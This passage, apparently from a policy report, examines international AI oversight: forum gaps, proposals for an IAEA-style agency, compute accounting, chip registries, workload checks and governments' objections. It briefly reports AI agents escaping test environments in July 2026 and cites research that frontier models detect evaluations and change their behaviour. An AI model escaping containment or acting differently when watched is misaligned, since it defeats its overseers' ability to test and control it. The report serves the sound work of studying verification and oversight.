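Critics of having many bodies worry most about gaps, because each organisation tends to define its own subject and assume that someone else will handle the rest. Suppose that a defence contractor trains an agent to analyse radar signals, and during a test the agent breaks into another country's air-traffic system. Even if everyone involved followed their own rules, no organisation would be responsible for the case. The Global Dialogue does not discuss military AI, and the talks in Geneva do not cover the agent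 because it is not a weapon. The EU's AI Act excludes it if its purpose is exclusively military. ICAO can examine how the affected country protects its air traffic, but not how the contractor tests its software.

Governments can also choose the forum that suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. Russia has long insisted that talks on autonomous weapons belong in the convention where it can block a decision. A company's home government might prefer a voluntary network to a treaty for similar reasons. Forum shopping can also lead to stronger rules. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved negotiations over patents and copyright from a UN agency, where developing countries could resist them, to trade talks, where rich countries could offer or withhold access to their markets. The resulting 1994 rules were much stricter. Powerful states chose the forum in both cases,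 and they seem likely to do so for AI.

Having many forums is also hard on small countries. In 2027 a diplomat who covers AI will have to follow the Global Dialogue, the new round of autonomous-weapons talks, the review conference on biological weapons, and any summits that governments call. The United States and China can send specialists to each, but a small country's mission in Geneva may have one person to cover them all, as well as trade and refugees.

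A single organisation would help that diplomat, but it would not remove the disagreement between the powers. One state could block all of its work at once if it decided by consensus, and the United States or China might refuse to join if it decided by majority vote. Drafting its founding treaty would also take years, during which the existing bodies might lose funding and attention.

A more modest remedy would be to connect the bodies that already exist. They could adopt one definition of an AI incident and pass on to each other reports that fall outside their own subjects. The scientific panel could then look for patterns across military and civilian cases, if the General Assembly widened the panel's mandate. This would close some of the gaps at little cost. It would not make an unwilling company open its records, because hardly any of these bodies has the right to demand access, and the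 EU's right applies only to models on its own market.

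## Could a new agency inspect AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material?

A new agency could probably check how many AI chips a country has and whether a very large training run is under way there, provided the country let inspectors in. Checking what a finished model can do would be much harder, and the agency might never be able to prove that nobody had kept a secret copy. How practical an "IAEA for AI" would be depends on which of these jobs states gave it.

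### Proposals for an agency

OpenAI made the idea prominent in May 2023, six months after it released ChatGPT. Its *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority over any project above a certain level of ability or compute. The authority could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how widely they released a model. Companies could follow some of these rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enforce them. The authority would be stronger than the IAEA, which reports on nuclear plants but cannot order a state to close one.

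The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures founded by Nelson Mandela, made a similar appeal the same month. They wanted a new global system, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, that would share the benefits of AI with poorer countries as well as control the dangers.

In July 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues made a more detailed proposal, which divided the work among four possible institutions. The first would build scientific agreement about the risks. The second would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The third would give more countries access to advanced AI, and the fourth would bring researchers and compute together for work on safety. Hatz counts this among the proposals that combine features of several existing bodies rather than simply copying the IAEA.

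Later that year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of agency, which would certify countries and mostly leave companies to national regulators. Belfield explains that they modeled it on the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering. A country whose regulator failed to enforce the agreed standards would lose its certificate. Other countries would then refuse imports that relied on its AI, and could refuse to sell it chips. The scheme covers only civilian AI, and it would put little pressure on the United States or China unless their customers were willing to stop buying from them.

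Belfield's agency would look at companies and data centres directly. It would have three tasks, which are to set standards, to monitor and inspect, and to promote research and wider access to AI. He expects it to grow in five steps:

1. National institutes test new frontier models.
2. They share methods and information through their international network.
3. Governments agree on common standards at AI summits.
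4. The agency compares what companies have promised with what regulators and independent testers find.
5. Inspectors begin trial visits to data centres.

A separate agreement would keep the most advanced chips from countries without certified regulation, much as suppliers restrict nuclear exports. Governments have begun the first two steps, but no international inspector has yet visited a data centre to check a training run. Belfield points out that the IAEA also began modestly, with rules covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

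*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, proposes a much more limited agency. It would maintain a body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model. This would mostly extend the work of the existing network of testing institutes to countries that cannot afford their own institute.

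In the autumn of 2026, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that states had governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and now had to do the same for AI. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and a member of The Elders, had already called for an international AI safety body after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments and companies made only voluntary commitments (*Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*). Ahmet Üzümcü ran the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, where he managed inspections of both governments and private factories.

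On 23 November Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that need it. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

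A framework does not have to include a new agency, since existing bodies could share the work. But "independent evaluation and oversight" would require somebody with the right to examine the models, and no UN body has that right. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to grant it.

Others at Bridgetown preferred tools that need no inspectors. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said the terms of sale should let a government that buys access to a model cut it off in an emergency. President Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which France had launched that month, before entering a market. His idea resembles the trade penalties in Trager's scheme, but nobody would certify that a company follows the principles.

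### Treaties to ban superintelligence

Belfield wants an agency that promotes frontier AI while making it safer, as the IAEA promotes nuclear power. Supporters of a ban doubt that superintelligence can be made safe in this way. An article in TIME gives three of their reasons: research on making AI follow human values has moved more slowly than AI itself, people disagree about which values AI should follow, and one well-behaved superintelligence would not necessarily stop a badly behaved one.

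PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed a treaty that would pause AI development worldwide. Under a milder version, states would agree now to stop later if tests suggested that people were about to lose control of AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it.

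The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, went further the next month and drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of what frontier models use. The agreement would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than about sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would also ban some research, because better methods could make small clusters dangerous.

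The limits are this low because a ban has to catch nearly every project. If an agency that enforces safety standards misses one company, the standards still make the others safer. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, one hidden project could be enough to cause a disaster. A ban would therefore need the best verification of any of these proposals, even for the smallest and least visible projects.

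Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that a comprehensive ban was practically impossible to verify because advanced projects are secret, AI has a very large number of users, and people can build it into many systems. He thought an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely for the same reasons. His objections are convincing when applied to a total ban, but weaker when applied to a limit on the largest training runs, which only a few organisations can afford.

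### How much compute a large training run takes

Critics often object that inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, whereas AI is software. Belfield replies that although a trained model is software, a company needs enormous amounts of equipment and electricity to make a frontier model.

Suppose that a company plans a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and that each of its chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The run then takes:

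10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 29 million chip-days

The company could use about 290,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would need about 400 MW, roughly the average demand of 300,000 American homes. It would need its own substation or power plant, and builders would work on it for many months before training began.

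| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW |

A developer could hide a run more easily by spreading it over a longer period. Over a year, the largest run in the table would still need about 79,000 chips and 110 MW, which is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk, needs no more power than an ordinary commercial data centre. The sixteen chips in the draft ban would fit in a cupboard, though at the speed assumed here they would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

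An agency could use the same arithmetic to keep accounts of compute, as the IAEA does for plutonium. Inspectors would multiply the number of chips at a site by their speed and the time elapsed, then subtract the operations the company had declared. A site with 300,000 chips can perform about 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. If the company could account for nearly all of those operations with customers' requests and declared training, it could not also have carried out a secret run of 10²⁷.

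Inspectors could miss smaller runs that fall within the measurement error. At this site, an error of 1 per cent amounts to 10²⁵ operations. The real error would probably be larger, because a chip's useful speed depends on the task and on how well engineers have tuned the software. With an error of 10 per cent, inspectors could miss a run of 10²⁶ operations. The IAEA has a similar problem at the largest plutonium plants it inspects, so it uses cameras and seals as well as accounts. An AI agency would also need evidence beyond its accounts.

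### Counting the chips

To keep such accounts, an agency first has to know where the chips are. Belfield proposes recording each advanced chip in a registry under a unique identity. Owners would report every sale, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check that they were at their registered locations. The system resembles car or firearm registration and requires no new science. Registration would be easiest to start at the factories, because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

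A registry would begin with a large gap, because companies have already sold millions of chips without one. China also makes its own AI chips and would have to open those factories' records. Smuggling shows how much a gap could matter. American prosecutors valued the chips in the smuggling network they broke up in 2025 at $160 million or more, which is about 5,300 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. If one buyer had obtained them all, the chips could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, the number Belfield gives for training GPT-4. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would have taken them nearly fifteen years.

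Chips could also help prove their location. A server sends a chip a message that only that chip can sign, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. This can show that a chip is not on another continent, but often not which side of a border it is on. An owner could also disconnect the chip, and inspectors would then have to ask to see it.

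*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes stronger controls built into the hardware. The paper's aim is a "pause button" that could stop all training above a set threshold. One of its authors works for PauseAI. A chip might count its operations and stop at a limit, or periodically need a new licence to keep working. Manufacturers could also build chips that communicate at high speed only with a fixed group of others, which would prevent an owner from combining many small clusters into a large one.

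Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware controls are not ready to use. Manufacturers would have to design them into new chips, which would take years to replace the old ones, and owners with a laboratory and plenty of time could try to break them. Under a licensing system, an attacker who obtained the agency's keys could also shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. Few governments would give a rival any influence over such a system.

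### Finding and visiting data centres

Satellites can already find the largest sites. The research group Epoch AI combines satellite pictures with building permits and other public records to estimate the capacity of big data centres, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Cooling equipment is especially useful for these estimates, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Records from electricity companies give a second estimate, unless the site generates its own power.

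This evidence shows a data centre's capacity but not how it is used. A 400 MW data centre may be used to train a new model or to answer questions from millions of customers, and the two uses look much the same from above. Satellites are also little help in finding sites that draw less than a few tens of megawatts, because there are too many similar buildings to examine. Aluminium smelters and bitcoin mines also use large amounts of electricity, but inspectors could rule them out with a visit.

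During a visit, inspectors could count racks, compare serial numbers with the registry and look for signs of tampering. They could also check for the fast connections between chips that large training runs depend on. These inspections could begin as soon as a government agreed to them, and the number of sites would be manageable. One study that Gomes cites found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries, though it did not count private or military data centres. Undeclared sites are a harder problem, as they were for the IAEA in Iraq, and an agency would need the right to visit them.

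### Checking what the chips are doing

The hardest part of an inspection is finding out what a known data centre is being used for without reading everything on its computers. Belfield proposes that auditors send puzzles to random chips. The puzzles can show that a supposedly idle chip is working, but not whether a busy one is doing the work its owner declared.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more informative check in 2023. During training, chips would occasionally save a record of the model's parameters. The company would later give inspectors an account of the whole run, including the data and the code. Inspectors would choose a few short stretches of the run at random, so a company giving a false account could not predict which parts would be tested. They would then repeat those stretches and check whether this produced the parameters the chips had recorded.

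Inspectors need relatively few random checks to detect undeclared work. Suppose that one chip in ten is doing such work and that a check always reveals it. Inspectors who examine 30 chips have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one, because the chance of missing all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If only one chip in a hundred is doing undeclared work, they need about 300 checks for a similar chance. The number of checks needed does not depend much on the size of the data centre.

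A check would not always reveal cheating. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so an honest rerun may not match exactly, and a dishonest company could try to pass off cheating as a rounding difference. Inspectors would also need a computer that both they and the company trusted. Modern training methods also make training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed, and producing these attempts looks very much like serving customers.

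Gomes is more confident in attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. Banks and cloud companies already use related technology to protect private data. Extending it to tens of thousands of chips owned by a government with strong reasons to cheat would be much harder, and Gomes accepts that older chips and concerns about civil liberties would cause problems. Workload checks as a whole are promising but are still limited to research and small trials.

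### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The IAEA's accounts depend on the fact that a plant that ships out 10 kg of plutonium has 10 kg less. Copying an AI model leaves the original unchanged, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete a dangerous model and still not know whether an employee or a foreign spy had another copy. Hatz notes that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware.

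The compute needed to train a model with a given ability also falls over time, whereas the plutonium needed for a basic bomb stays about the same. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that pace continued, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about four and a half years, and the power needed to train it would fall from 400 MW to 4 MW even if chips did not improve.

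Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly lower the compute threshold. They would test models on a broad range of tasks and revise the threshold whenever a model reached an established level of performance with less compute than before. But each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection, and after a few years the agency might have to watch thousands of sites instead of dozens. A compute threshold would therefore be useful only for a limited time, and that time would be shorter if AI speeds up research that reduces the compute needed for training.

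Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Ten data centres of 40 MW each would still be visible to satellites, but a hundred of 4 MW would blend in with ordinary ones. The sites have to exchange updates to the model, and slow connections between them delay training, although engineers have found ways to make these exchanges less frequent. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁷, so it does not show that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

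Military and civilian AI run on the same chips, so a data centre used for drug research can be switched to planning air strikes the same day with no change to its hardware. Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, Xinhua reports. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes months of enrichment or reprocessing, which inspectors can watch for. Armed forces that opened their data centres to AI inspectors might reveal how they plan to fight, but if they kept them closed, a government could train a forbidden model in one of them.

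Finally, an agency could not measure a model's abilities as reliably as a laboratory can measure the proportion of uranium-235 in a sample. Two competent laboratories will agree closely on that proportion, and the uranium does not change when someone measures it. Testers can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it, but a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because they may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

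A model may also behave differently because someone is testing it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI, including the IAEA as an analogy. Trade secrecy can prevent outsiders from examining a program that helps judges with sentencing, but a court could order the company to disclose it. Recent frontier models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to their parameters and training records does not solve this problem. Rost rated only six cases, without other raters, and offers the conclusions as hypotheses. However, Anthropic met the same difficulty in practice when it tried to recreate its models' break-ins.

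### What the review of the nuclear analogy found

Many of the 43 works that Hatz reviewed discuss an IAEA for AI, and most of these stress the idea's limits. They cite the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly, the large role of private companies, and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many conclude that states should not copy any single institution.

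Researchers disagree about how hard it would be to verify an AI agreement. Mauricio Baker, one of the more hopeful, studied nuclear arms control and argued that states could reduce the problem to a level they had handled before. They would have to focus on hardware and develop the methods and institutions in advance. Governments that wait until they want a treaty may find that the tools to verify it are still years away.

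Other researchers look for agreements that need less inspection. Some would limit only specific military uses that both sides want to avoid. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which a limited number of states have advanced AI, accept rules on how they use it and share the benefits. Monitoring would be less intrusive, but the countries left out would have the same complaint as those without nuclear weapons.

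Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that it gives researchers a precise language for rivalry between states, helps them avoid approaches that failed, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. These benefits don't depend on AI resembling uranium, and they are reasonable grounds for studying nuclear history, but they give little support for copying the IAEA's inspections. The review also covers only English-language works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so it probably includes few researchers who think the comparison is a waste of time.

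### Inspectors and trade secrets

An inspector who understands frontier AI well enough to catch cheating could also steal ideas. They could remember a new training method after a short conversation, and it might be worth billions to a competitor. The risk to states is larger still if the method gives them a military advantage. A model's parameters are easier to protect, because nobody can memorise a trillion of them and guards can search visitors for storage devices.

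These fears have some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The IAEA lets states refuse individual inspectors, and an AI agency would probably have to do the same. A state could abuse this right by refusing the most capable inspectors. The agency would also have trouble finding staff without ties to either side, because a few companies employ so many of the people with the right skills.

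Chemical weapons inspectors have partial solutions for protecting a site's secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site under challenge inspection can cover sensitive equipment and remove confidential papers, as long as it addresses the inspectors' concerns another way. Nuclear scientists have gone further and designed instruments that examine a warhead without revealing how it works. These instruments measure the radiation inside a sealed system and show only a green or red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, but never used them to verify real disarmament.

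A similar arrangement could work for AI. The company would load its model or its training records into a sealed computer, the inspectors would load their tests, and the computer would report only whether the model had passed. This would keep the company's model secret, along with the inspectors' questions about biological weapons, which they may not want to reveal. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the computer, and engineers would have to build one large enough to run a frontier model.

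Cooperation on nuclear safety suggests that technical methods alone are not enough. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple technology was easier to share, while complex technology required a good deal of trust because experts had to work closely together and risked exposing sensitive information. An AI agency would do well to start with checks that reveal little, such as counting chips, and examine companies' code only after its inspectors have earned some trust.

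### Which promises an agency could check

The table sorts some possible commitments by how soon an agency could verify them, assuming that the states concerned agreed to let it try.

| Commitment | Main method | When |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every very large data centre | Satellites, electricity records and visits | Now |
| Register new advanced chips | Factory records and random visits | Now, with a gap for older chips |
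| Publish safety policies and test results | Comparison with regulators' and testers' findings | Now |
| Isolate dangerous tests from the internet | Visits, network records and trial attacks | Now, but not with certainty |
| Declare every training run above 10²⁷ operations | Compute accounts | Roughly now, precisely after more research |
| Do no undeclared training at a declared site | Random checks on workloads | After more research |
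| Keep chips within a compute limit | Controls built into the hardware | After more research and years of replacing chips |
| Keep models below an agreed level of ability | Tests by independent experts | After more research, and perhaps never reliably |
| Delete a model and keep no copies | None | Perhaps never |
| Stop all research that could lead to superintelligence | Whistleblowers and spies | Perhaps never |

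The commitment to isolate tests is the most relevant to what went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a faulty setup, which an outside inspector with a checklist might well have found. OpenAI's agents got out through a server that staff believed was safe, so an inspector could easily have missed the problem too. Inspectors who asked to see OpenAI's records in June might still have noticed the message board.

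Some promises about military AI would also be hard to verify. A state can show visitors that an officer has to approve a nuclear launch, but it is unlikely to show them the software that ranks incoming warnings, and it could change that software after they left. Other governments would have to rely on intelligence and on the state's interest in avoiding an accident.

An international commitment on AI can have value even if no one is ever able to verify it. States banned biological weapons without any inspectors, and the ban gives scientists and officials a reason to refuse or report such work. But the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the ban, and a state that feared a rival's superintelligence would take little comfort from a promise it could not check.

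Guterres's one-year deadline looks realistic for a few of the commitments that an agency could check now. In that time, states could agree on what they must declare, and perhaps on a trial visit to one data centre in each willing country, but they could not set up anything like the IAEA. The IAEA started work almost four years after Eisenhower proposed it, and its members took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to agree on stronger inspections. At the estimated pace of improvement in training methods, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about 98 per cent in four years, so an agency designed around the data centres of 2026 might start work with the wrong threshold.

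## Why do some governments and scholars reject international oversight?

Several governments would oppose an international AI inspectorate even if it were feasible. American officials think it would slow innovation and take decisions away from elected governments, and the Russian government thinks each state should control AI for itself. Many poorer countries want global rules but have reason not to trust the Security Council to write them. Some scholars worry that treating AI as a security threat itself causes harm.

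### Sovereignty and innovation

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has put the American case to the Council twice. In September 2025, he warned that broad overregulation stifles innovation, encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. He counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. New India Abroad's *US totally rejects global AI governance* reports that in New Delhi in February 2026 he complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue maintain an "atmosphere of fear". He held to this position after the break-ins of that summer, telling the Council that September that rapid advances at the frontier were no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭.

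Opponents object partly on grounds of accountability. American voters can remove a president whose AI policy they dislike, but not a UN official. A world authority that controlled compute would also be very powerful. If it made a bad rule, or a hostile government gained influence over it, developers could not move to another country with better rules.

The administration also worries about who would write the rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), criticizes "burdensome regulations" and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

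Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, made a more positive argument on 25 June 2026. He proposed "innovation sovereignty", which he measured by a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Some governments, he said, instead think sovereignty means building and controlling every layer of AI technology at home. Under his proposal, countries would specialise and rely on trusted partners for the rest. One might make equipment for chip factories, for example, and buy its models from the United States.

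Helberg spoke at an unfortunate time, when the Commerce Department's order of 12 June still barred every foreign customer from Anthropic's two newest models. A country that relies on a partner for AI needs some assurance that the partner will not cut it off without warning, and a declaration of shared principles does not provide that.

Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* points out that Kratsios did not explain how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic started abroad with AI's help, or from a war with China brought on by a race to superintelligence. This is a good reply where the danger begins in another country, but it is less effective against the claim that Washington can deal with American companies by itself, which it could do if it chose to.

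How much international oversight would hinder innovation depends on the rule. A duty to report serious incidents would burden a large company very little, while a cap on training runs could make it lose its lead. American officials seldom make this distinction in their speeches. They reasonably fear an agency that could shut down the world's chips, but the United States also voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, which does not even make recommendations.

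### What the United States will agree to

Sources differ on what Kratsios rejected in 2025. Klare quotes him as rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI", but the UN's summary has "centralized control in global governance", which would leave room for a looser form of global governance. His 2026 statement fits Klare's version better. The Center on International Cooperation reports him saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had gone further the day before, calling proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Trump also promised not to stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

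The United States still works with other governments on AI. Helberg said in early June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though it had not yet decided how far to go, Nextgov reports. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and rare minerals. In June it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). In September it agreed to a dialogue with China.

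The United States therefore cooperates on AI when it can choose its partners and keep the final say. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, describes the administration and its allies as isolated in insisting that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments. That seems right about safety, but the 34 signatures suggest that the American message on growth appeals to many. A government can also want both growth and safety. Greece joined Pax Silica in June and in September asked the Security Council to examine AI.

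Other countries cannot easily establish international oversight without American support. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, says that any UN role beyond hosting blunt discussions would require convincing Washington, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

### Russia's case for national control

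Alexander Lepkin, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, agreed at the September 2026 meeting that people must keep control of AI. But he said that each state should set its own controls, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭. On this view, no state should have to follow a rule it never accepted.

The word "intergovernmental" also suggests that companies should not help to make international rules. That objection is fair, since three of the four briefers at the meeting were chief executives. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies released new models within about a week of calling for slower development, according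 to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Diplomats who negotiated without the companies, though, would know less about how the technology fails. Most of what governments know about the July break-ins came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

A worse drawback of consensus is that any one state can block the rest. Russia reportedly used that power in Geneva in November to remove prohibitions on autonomous weapons from the final text. An agreement on frontier AI reached by consensus would contain only what the most reluctant government could accept.

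National control may not serve Russia well. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so if an agent escaped from one of their tests and got into Russian networks, Moscow would have had no say in how the company ran the test. Russia probably accepts this risk because it cares more about keeping foreigners away from its military systems and avoiding Western-drafted rules.

### Who would make the rules

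Long before AI, countries complained that nine votes on the Security Council can bind 193 countries, 178 of which have no seat there at any given time. AI makes this worse. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to UN panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. Both countries have a veto, so the Council could impose rules on a start-up in Nairobi much more easily than on OpenAI or DeepSeek.

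African leaders linked the issue to the continent's history at the Council's 2025 debate, according to the United Nations summary. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said Africa had suffered after every critical invention, citing gunpowder as an example. Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent refused to become a "lab rat" for new technology.

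Kabba still favored a global framework over leaving AI to national governments. He wanted it to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". National regulation would give Sierra Leone even less influence than the Council does, because the country has no vote in Washington or Beijing. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital-rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that a handful of companies and their host governments control whether the AI race slows down. She thought the UN could at least keep other countries from becoming "simply the track" for it.

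Some small states do want the Council to act. Liberia, an elected member, argued in September 2026 that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a defence. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Council's 2014 Ebola resolution aimed to help Liberia, among other countries, so Liberia has seen the Council be useful in an emergency that nobody caused on purpose.

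Many governments want help with AI skills, infrastructure and access, which the Council cannot give them. Before the Global Dialogue met in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank this help, known as capacity-building, first, while most other groups put safety first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined capacity-building with safety by promising countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. A similar bargain on AI might offer cheap access to models and compute to countries that report incidents and supervise their data centres. But the United States and China would have to supply most of that access, and nobody can compel them to.

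The General Assembly would be a fairer place than the Security Council to negotiate such a bargain, but only the Council can order states to keep to it. A sensible compromise would be for the Assembly to write the general rules and the Council to deal only with emergencies, although the veto would still protect the two leading AI powers.

### China's support for the UN

China presents itself as the ally of countries that feel left out. The News International reports that at the September 2026 meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against major powers using their dominance in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and said AI should remain "a shared asset for all humanity". He also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation. Another Chinese envoy, Li Song, said in April that China firmly supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to China Daily's *Envoy* (2026).

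This position suits China's interests. In December 2024 Fu told the Council that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", as China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports. American controls on the sale of advanced chips are the most important barrier China faces in AI, and a UN principle of equal access would make them harder to defend. China also asked the Council for more open-source cooperation, which would help Chinese companies because they make many of the most widely used open-weight models. Finally, the United States and its allies are a minority in a forum where every country has a vote.

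China is also building its own organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. The headquarters will probably be in Shanghai, according to Tanner and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with support for the UN as the main channel. Christopher Landau, the American deputy secretary of state, attacked the UN and the Chinese organisation in the same sentence in June, Prokerala reports, as if they were one threat. Treating them that way may be a mistake for a government that wants to limit Chinese influence, because countries that find the UN weak and the United States uninterested have more reason to join China's organisation.

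China has been less keen on commitments that would restrict its own developers. Before the General Assembly opened, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither China nor the United States supported the call, according to Roytburg. China is not publicly known to have offered foreign inspectors access to its data centres.

Still, self-interest does not make a proposal wrong. France and Britain also want rules that suit countries with smaller AI industries, and the United States wants as few rules as possible for the industry it leads. If other governments doubt that China is sincere, they could ask it to accept a specific duty, such as reporting when one of its companies loses control of an AI agent.

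### Securitisation

The objection from scholars draws on a theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security, whatever the actual size of the danger. In their account, someone with authority claims that a threat endangers the existence of something valuable (the "referent object"), such as a state, a people or the environment. The speaker then argues that saving it justifies breaking the normal rules, for example by acting in secret or without a vote. This is a "securitising move", and it succeeds if the audience whose support the speaker needs accepts the claim.

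Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can question the facts and propose alternatives. To them, treating an issue as a security matter was a sign that ordinary politics had failed, though they accepted that it is sometimes necessary, such as when an army is about to invade.

By this standard, France made a securitising move in September 2026 that has not succeeded. It presented frontier AI as a danger to international peace, but its audience, the Council members, was divided, and the Council took no exceptional measures. The American order of June 2026 is much closer to a complete case of securitisation. The Commerce Department cited security, acted alone and gave few reasons, and Anthropic obeyed within hours.

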